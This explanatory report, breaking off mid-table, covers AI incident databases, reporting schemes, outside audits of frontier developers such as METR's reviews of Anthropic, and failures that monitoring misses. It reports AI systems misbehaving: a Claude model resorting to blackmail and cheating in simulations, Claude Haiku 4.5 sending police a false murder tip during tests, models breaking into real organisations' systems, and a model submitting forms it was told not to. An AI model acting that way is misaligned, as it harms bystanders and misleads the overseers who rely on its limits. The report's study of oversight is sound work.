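The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead runs a monitor that collects news articles and uses AI models to pick out those that describe an incident or a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The summary of a typical entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), is labelled "AI generated". It describes laboratory simulations in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail and cheating under pressure, and includes a note that no real-world harm occurred. The OECD states in a disclaimer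 that entries do not represent its official views.

Both databases depend heavily on the press. An experiment at a famous company got an entry, but 24 part-time workers who went without benefit for a month probably would not, unless a journalist heard about them. A rise in yearly entries may mean that AI is causing more harm or that newspapers are more interested in it. The databases are still useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur, and people can add a failure without a company's permission. An engineer about to install a benefits assistant could use them to learn what might go wrong, but not how likely it is.

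The European Commission wants its Article 73 reports to be compatible with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework. If that works, the monitor could one day be used to compare what companies tell regulators with what journalists find. Incidents that appear in only one of the two sources would point to gaps in the other.

### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the text, which began "I may have information regarding this case". The model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the fields for a name and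 contact details were blank.

The sender was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The company had it invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything "destructive", but did not mention forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says its view may change.

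Claude's false tip to a Philadelphia crime website went to spam, and the police have not explained why. It never reached the unit that vets tips, so no detective spent time on it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

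Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). ITmedia's Japanese report *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが"軽微な違反"をやりたい放題* (2026) says the company told them on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. The police say they met the company that day. They called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

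Of those 81 days, 72 passed before anyone at Anthropic knew, and nine more passed between discovery and notification. The transcript existed all along, so recording had worked and the failure was in selecting cases for review.

Anthropic was searching its transcripts for most of that time. It began on 23 July, five days after the tip, but it started with cybersecurity evaluations, in which models practise breaking into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and a fourth case turned up among them in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed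 signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases "of similar or worse severity".

The company published that result on 9 September, and the tip came to light 19 days later. The tip doesn't contradict the result, since a false tip is less severe than a break-in. The wide search may not have included the transcript, or Claude may have read it and seen nothing that looked like an attack. Reviewers who look for one kind of misconduct can easily miss another, even when they look at almost everything.

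Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made the case and others public on 9 October. The company withheld organisations' names, partly at their request, and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police put out their own statement just before the report appeared, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* quoted them as saying they did so in the interests of transparency.

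Anthropic ended the testing process that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Search Engine Journal adds that the company is repairing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions, and has installed measures to detect and block unwanted actions. When Anthropic ran these measures on the reported cases, they stopped every one. Stopping known cases is a minimum requirement, and a better test would use misconduct that the engineers hadn't seen.

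Adding "do not submit forms" to the instructions might not have been enough. In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Cutting off access is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's understanding of the website. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier safeguard, a classifier that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. That classifier might have had nothing to block here, since the model that wrote the tip was supposed to be on the internet.

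None of the five schemes seems to have obliged Anthropic to report the tip. It injured nobody, it was not a medical matter, and the model was not part of a high-risk system under EU law. If California's 15-day limit had applied, the company would have met it with six days to spare, because the limit runs from discovery. It would have missed New York's 72-hour limit. No deadline in the table would have made the 72 days before the company knew about the tip a violation.

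Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert, quoted by Reuters, who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they never detected or disclosed. The suspicion is reasonable, but the Philadelphia case is weak evidence for it, since the public knows about that case because the company looked.

### Would people report more if nobody blamed them?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

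The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees a report. If a pilot reports within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. The programme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

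The case for copying this in AI is that the first people to notice a fault often helped to cause it, as handler 212 did when he accepted the wrong refusal. An engineer whose instructions left out forms is in a similar position. Mandatory schemes don't solve this problem, because the duty falls on the company, which can't report what its staff don't tell it. Fear of blame may also partly explain why so many device reports contain so little, since a manufacturer's lawyers have reason to keep them short.

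There are good objections to copying aviation's voluntary reporting system for AI. Pilots are on board the aeroplane, so they have a strong personal reason to want faults fixed, whereas an AI developer seldom suffers from a wrong refusal. Removing names works when thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies build frontier models, and people in the field could probably tell which one a detailed report was about. Companies might also use immunity to avoid penalties by confessing in time. And voluntary reports can't be used to estimate how often failures happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

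Supporters of mandatory reporting can also argue that fear of admitting fault is no excuse for silence, because filing a report is not an admission. The Commission says so explicitly for general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the FDA has a similar rule. This should reassure companies only a little, since a claimant's lawyer can still use the facts in a report to decide where to look.

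Aviation uses both mandatory and confidential reporting. Airlines must notify the US accident investigators immediately after a crash, and they get no immunity for doing so. A confidential programme handles everything less serious. California has taken a small step in this direction. It requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for warnings about catastrophic risks, and it protects those who use it. An AI version of the aviation programme would need to be run by an organisation that neither regulates AI companies nor sells to them, and its waiver of penalties would have to exclude anyone who hid a fault for months.

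Such a programme would suit near misses like the Philadelphia tip, which fall below every legal threshold. But it would have cut at most the last nine days, because nobody at Anthropic had anything to report until 28 September. To shorten the other 72 days, a regulator would have to require companies to search for failures, as Article 72 will for high-risk systems, and to publish how long each one went unnoticed. The Commission's draft form already includes the dates needed to calculate that.

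## Who audits from outside, and how much are they allowed to see?

The benefits office reports that 2.5% of June's decisions were wrong. Everyone who produced that figure works for the office, and a higher figure would have embarrassed the office. The ministry might therefore hire an outside auditor to draw a fresh sample and decide the cases again. An outsider who checks the current regulations could also spot an outdated rule that the whole office still applies.

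### What an auditor has to settle first

The ministry and the auditor have to agree on what the audit will cover. If it covers only the assistant's recommendations, the scanner goes unchecked even if the result is clean. New York City's law on hiring software is similarly narrow and requires audits only for bias. The ministry and the auditor also need a standard, such as the office's 2% limit and a definition of a wrong decision.

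The auditor then needs access to the files and logs, not only the office's summary of them. Greater access requires tighter security, because a copy of claimants' payslips on the auditor's laptop is one more that somebody can steal.

Pay and the right to publish affect how freely the auditor can report bad news. An auditor whom the provider pays and can replace next year has a reason to be lenient, and experiments on auditors' pay suggest that this incentive matters. If the provider can also block publication, the public sees only the reports the provider allows.

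### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have worked out these terms in the most detail, for companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. They want auditors to judge the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. A company's public chatbot might be well controlled while its engineers use a stronger internal model with wider permissions. Or the company might protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

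One paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are the paper's own loose estimates, and its dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would start soon.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
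| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, backed by tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

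At AAL-1, a small team runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, reads what the company provides and interviews a few key people. It might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The team takes most of the company's statements on trust, so it would miss an undisclosed system or a written policy that nobody follows. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit.

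An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, check that the audited model is the one customers get, and compare release checklists with what staff say happens in practice. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. The auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

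At AAL-3, auditors stay for years and follow major training runs and releases as they happen. Someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. A company would need something like tampered monitoring equipment or several colluding parties to fool the auditors.

At AAL-4, auditors assume the company may cheat and use methods borrowed from the verification of arms-control treaties. Several independently chosen teams arrive unannounced, check the hardware and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. The auditors could still miss a way of cheating that nobody had thought of.

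The benefits office example shows how much the lower levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor would send the assistant invented applications and read the manual, but would probably miss the old rulebook page because the assistant only sometimes retrieved it. An AAL-2 auditor with a sample of the logs could see which page the assistant had used in each sampled case.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor who is refused access without justification should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. To make refusals rarer, they suggest letting auditors read secrets on company premises or on monitored laptops. A more technical option is a sealed computing environment, where the auditor can test the model without copying it and the company cannot watch the tests. Anthropic and the UK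 AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in use.

### What the companies' own forum describes

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, describes a narrower practice in which outsiders do three things for those members. They check the developer's own tests by rerunning them, asking whether the tests measure the right thing, or following the reasoning from results to safety claims. They test the model with methods they choose themselves. They also supply expertise or extra staff, for example when a test involves classified knowledge about weapons.

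The paper explicitly excludes broader auditing and legal compliance checks. Its approach lets the developer decide whether and when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look. Brundage and colleagues would instead let auditors set their own criteria and widen the scope when something looks wrong.

Narrow assessments are still useful. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who rerun a test often find mistakes in the original set-up or hidden bias in the scoring. Members' assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold, which is a sensible use of scarce experts. But rerunning the developer's tests will not reveal a risk that the developer never tested for. The Forum also acknowledges that assessors' results are hard to compare because the field has no technical standards for these tests.

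### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Four layers of control make up the accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises:

| Layer | What the company promises |
|---|---|
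| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them out of systems they should not enter |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and see that problems get fixed |

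The accord is voluntary. No court can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories left open whether governments should later turn the measures into law.

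On 3 December, the companies agreed with the administration to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

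The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the companies must have minimum standards for judging the controls. This could be useful if the auditors help find gaps in the drafts, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging a company against it. The White House statement also has the auditor "monitoring" model safety, whereas under the accord the auditor assesses whether the company's own monitoring works.

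The accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor, and it names no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also leaves independence undefined and sets no rules on conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope, and publish a favourable result that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

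Both objectors earn their living from audits. Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells the accredited services she recommends, as the article states. Strict qualifications would bring such firms business and might shut out cheaper competitors or non-profits. Still, anyone can confirm the gap in the accord by reading its text.

The California bill that became SB 53 once required third-party audits to check whether large developers kept their safety promises, but according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, legislators removed the requirement shortly before the final votes.

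### Who checks the auditors?

Certification firms already do some outside auditing. They visit an organisation and check its arrangements against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI that covers policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections. If the organisation meets the standard, they issue a certificate, which usually lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year in between.

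A general standard for certification firms covers impartiality, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds requirements on their competence and on how they plan such audits. A national accreditation body then checks the firms. Signatories could agree to hire only firms accredited this way, which would answer much of Desai's objection.

A certificate would answer only part of the question, because it covers how an organisation manages AI, not how well a particular system performs. The benefits office could hold one while the assistant was still retrieving last year's earnings limit. A good certification auditor might prevent the next such error by asking who removes old pages from the rulebook, but would not normally decide 400 applications again or test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Schellman issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but the reviews of Anthropic's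 risk reports in 2026 still found serious weaknesses in the company's evidence.

Desai points to a newer product that combines the two kinds of check, pairing an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Brundage and colleagues propose a graded accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors". They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and can punish the firms that audit American listed companies.

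### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented outside reviews of a frontier company are of Anthropic, by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In the earlier *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied being an auditor and described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, with no formal arrangement or commitment to give it access. By November 2026 METR had published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

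| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Risk that models automate research, in the February report | The report and some non-public material | No specific redactions put to METR for comment | Risk very low, but the report's evidence did not establish it |
| 20 October | Risk that models act against their developer's wishes, in the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
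| 5 November | Risk that models automate research, in the August report | A private version and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |
| 5 November | Pace of development | Internal data over about 11 weeks; staff interviews | Could redact, and redacted a lot | Progress about twice as fast as a year earlier |

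In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that earlier METR research had shown how poorly people estimate such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because its own separate tests indicated that the model could not do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing it.

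METR published its original review alongside a version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what changed in response to criticism. But Anthropic's report relies heavily on evidence that the public can't see, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that the reviewers did not examine whether the company was right to leave it out.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the internal version of the August report. They called the review "relatively lightweight", and it falls short even of AAL-1 because it involved no new tests of the models. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers accepted that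 the risk was probably low, but they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

### What redaction does to a finding

For the November work, Anthropic gave METR much more access. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers studied scores for unreleased models, forecasts and data on training, and interviewed staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the work. Some of their evidence was soft, including informal polls in which staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as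 productive as without AI. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on similar evidence.

According to METR's statement, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, because much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

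In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that redacting "a lot" had made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

His argument is plausible for the details of training methods. But a company also has reason to hide embarrassing facts, and readers can't tell from a redaction whether the missing fact is embarrassing or dangerous. It is therefore important that reviewers be allowed to say that a redaction exists and that a conclusion depended on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that METR had this right, and describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.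 A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts and judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. A company could satisfy more sceptics by letting a regulator read the full text.

An unfavourable finding does not bind the company. METR thought it plausible that the models covered by the August report had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that it had not crossed the threshold for that risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, considers this decision indefensible given METR's findings on the pace of development. In Anthropic's defence, METR's estimate concerned a stronger internal model, though thezvi thinks the two are close in ability.

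Anthropic also sets its own threshold for automated research, and the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to that threshold among the changes since the previous edition. Companies may have good reasons to revise a safety threshold, but an outside auditor who judges a company against its own threshold is using a standard that the company can change.

### Researchers with a desk at the company

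On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the terms appear to have improved during the negotiations.

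Anthropic is planning three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, apart from redactions. METR is the only one in the top tier. Readers of an outside assessment of Anthropic therefore need to know which tier it came from, because an absence of bad news means less when the company can withhold permission to publish.

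Even the top tier excludes customer data, privileged legal documents and model architecture. Excluding customer data protects people like the benefits claimants, but it also limits what METR can find out about systems in use. If a version of Claude ran inside the benefits assistant, the six researchers could examine how Anthropic looks for misuse and failures, but somebody with access to the office's files would have to examine the applications that the assistant got wrong.

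METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could request redactions but could not approve or block publication. They could also withdraw without METR announcing it. That clause probably made it easier to recruit four rivals, but readers could not know whether a fifth company had started and withdrawn.

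### Is METR independent, and is it big enough?

Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, so those who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access and computing credits that it also uses for its own research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR is therefore not entirely independent of those companies.

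There are personal ties as well. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion article, repeats reports that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also points to links between METR's staff and effective altruism, a movement that some people close to Anthropic have been involved in. The article gives no example of METR softening a finding because of these ties. Still, financial auditors generally have to disclose close relationships even when no one can show that they did harm, and the same rule makes sense for AI auditors.

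METR has publicly said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that a survey answer was miscounted and that a threshold had plausibly been crossed, none of which a lenient reviewer would be likely to volunteer. But it also agreed that the risk was low in each of the reviews in the table. A lenient reviewer would have agreed whether or not the risk was low, so the agreement alone doesn't show whether METR was lenient. Several evaluators with the same access and different funders would help. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments announced in August 2026, which should at least make METR less dependent on any single company's goodwill.

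The other doubt is whether the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and have had decades to develop the process. Six people with an employee's access also receive the same flood of documents as an employee, and will spend much of their time keeping up. Krell would still rather have the arrangement than not, and John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed it in the same article as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

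Small teams can find faults. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, and a two-person team did the same at OpenAI in October, according to METR. Those findings don't address Krell's worry about the areas nobody reaches, but random selection partly would. If the six drew 300 internal incident records at random and found that staff had handled all of them properly, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% were mishandled, however large the company. They still could not rule out a single concealed disaster, which is what most people want them to find.

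Every outsider with deep access is also a new target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Yearly audits of the large platforms

The EU already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. The audit covers their duties under the Act, including risk assessments, moderation reports and the statements of reasons in the public database.

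The law covers several points that the White House accord does not. An auditing firm may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform has to give it access to all relevant data and premises. When an audit is not fully positive, the platform has one month to explain in writing what it will do about each recommendation, or why it will do nothing. The platform may remove confidential information from the published report, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full text, whereas no equivalent body sees what Anthropic redacts.

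Large accounting firms do much of the auditing. In the first round, EY audited Google's services and KPMG audited TikTok, while X used the consultancy FTI Consulting and Wikipedia used Holistic AI, which specialises in assessing AI. The platforms published the first reports in late 2024.

For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails a minor reporting rule can get the same overall opinion as one that ignores a serious risk to children. Readers have to check the individual conclusions to see the difference. An auditor can also give no opinion on a duty if the report explains why.

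The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, several months before the first audit reports came out. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for the deceptive design of its blue check mark, the poor state of its public archive of advertisements, and its obstruction of researchers who wanted public data. The Commission had already named all three problems in its preliminary findings, so the first published audit did not alert it to any of them. Audit conclusions on duties that a regulator has not yet questioned would better test whether auditors find problems first.

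Auditors and regulators may also reach different verdicts because they ask different questions. An auditor could find that X followed its published procedure when it awarded the blue mark. The Commission asked whether the mark misled users, who might take it as proof of identity even though anyone could buy it. Article 37 auditors often have to test compliance with broad duties, such as reducing "systemic risks", and the easiest standard to use is the platform's own interpretation of those duties.

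Trujillo and colleagues found that all eight platforms' reports still conflicted with the EU database after each platform had been through at least one audit round. The researchers had only the published data, but an Article 37 auditor can ask for a platform's internal logs and find out which source is right.

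## What stays hidden even when the process works as designed?

Suppose the benefits office keeps complete logs, its reviewers read a random sample every month, and an outside auditor can open any file. Some faults would still go unnoticed, because the evidence of them never reaches the files or can't be seen in any single file.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The correct decision in a case often becomes known late, and the delay alone can make a system seem to improve. Suppose tribunals eventually overturn 60 of the refusals that the office issues in any month, 10 of them within three months and the rest spread evenly over the following year. At the end of September, a chart would show 10 overturned refusals for June and about 35 for the previous December. People might wrongly credit the difference to an update made to the assistant in the spring. The office can avoid this by comparing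 months at the same age, but then it has to wait until the end of September to judge June. Reviewers can decide a sample of June's cases again within days, but they see only the file, and a tribunal may hear from a former employer whose letter never reached the file.

Sometimes a system's decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was correct. Suppose a bank's software approves 7,000 of 10,000 loan applicants, and 4% of those default. It refused the other 3,000 because it predicted that 20% of them would default. If the true figure is 8%, the bank turned away 2,760 people who would have repaid, and its records will never show this because none of them got a loan.

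The bank could find out by lending to 100 of the refused applicants, chosen at random. If eight default, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%, so the prediction of 20% was too high. The bank would lose money on those eight loans. A cheaper method is to compare strict and lenient loan officers who receive similar applications, because the applicants approved only by lenient officers show how borderline refusals would have turned out. This comparison gives no information about applicants whom every officer refuses.

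A hospital can't leave patients untreated to see whether a warning was right. If an alert prompts a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record. An alert that goes off after the doctor has noticed the infection may look like a success.

### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, supplied a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

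"External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients" compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model's AU-ROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's own figures had been between 0.76 and 0.83.

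Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 the company revised the model, adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

Later work found another reason the alarm had seemed better than it was. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues studied about 77,000 hospital stays at the same university. The Epic model's AU-ROC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to about chance level when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors use when they suspect an infection. The model may have been picking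 up signs that doctors were already worried.

The hospitals had records of the scores and alerts, but to judge the alarm, someone also had to work out independently which patients had sepsis and when doctors first suspected it. This work is slow, and few developers plan for it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found a post-release surveillance plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA.

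### Drift, and what it does not show

When right answers are slow to arrive, an office can monitor the inputs instead. Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in the relationship between those cases and the right answers. Software can detect a change in the cases within a day, because it only has to compare this month's applications with last month's. But the right answers can change while the cases look the same, and this comparison would miss that.

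When parliament raised the earnings limit on 1 April, the applications that reached the benefits office that week looked just like those from the week before. A drift monitor would have detected no change, although the correct decision had changed for everyone earning between €500 and €600.

The monitor can also raise false alarms. If a factory closes and several hundred older workers with redundancy pay apply, the monitor will raise an alarm, but the assistant may handle their applications as well as anyone else's. The office receives about 16,000 applications a month, so even a trivial shift in average age could be statistically significant. An alarm based on significance alone might go off every month.

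If the office knows how often the assistant errs on each type of applicant, it can at least calculate the effect of a changing mix:

overall error rate = sum of (share of applicants × error rate) over all types

If part-time workers went from 10% to 20% of applicants, for example, their 7% error rate would raise the overall rate from about 3% to 3.4%. But this assumes that the error rate for each type of applicant hasn't changed, which only new correct answers can confirm.

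The pandemic produced examples of both patterns in hospitals. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found that Covid-19 visibly changed the chest X-rays reaching a classification model, but the model's overall performance stayed about the same. The sepsis model did worse because fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as reliably as it had in the training data. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts in April 2020 because Covid patients set off so many false ones, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

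A drift alarm is a good reason to read more cases, especially of the kind that has become more common. But neither an alarm nor the absence of one shows whether accuracy has fallen.

### Use that nobody records

An overloaded claims handler might photograph a doctor's note, paste the text into a chatbot on his own phone, and ask whether the claimant is fit for work. The office's log would show that he opened the file and refused the claim, but not that he used a chatbot, which may have misread the note. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues raised this problem, including staff who have approved tools but still prefer their personal accounts.

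The office can check its own network for traffic to chatbot sites, but that misses an employee's phone that isn't on the network. It could ask staff, but they would have reason to lie. A survey method called randomised response gives them less reason. Each employee is asked whether they have used a private chatbot for work and privately tosses a coin. They answer "yes" on heads and truthfully on tails. If 130 of 200 employees answer "yes", about 100 of them did so because the coin landed heads. The remaining 30 or so are about 30% of the 100 who answered truthfully, give or take 13 percentage points. A "yes" doesn't reveal whether that employee used a chatbot. The office still won't know which decisions were affected.

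Unrecorded use also happens well beyond the office:

| Where it happens | Example | What partly helps | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
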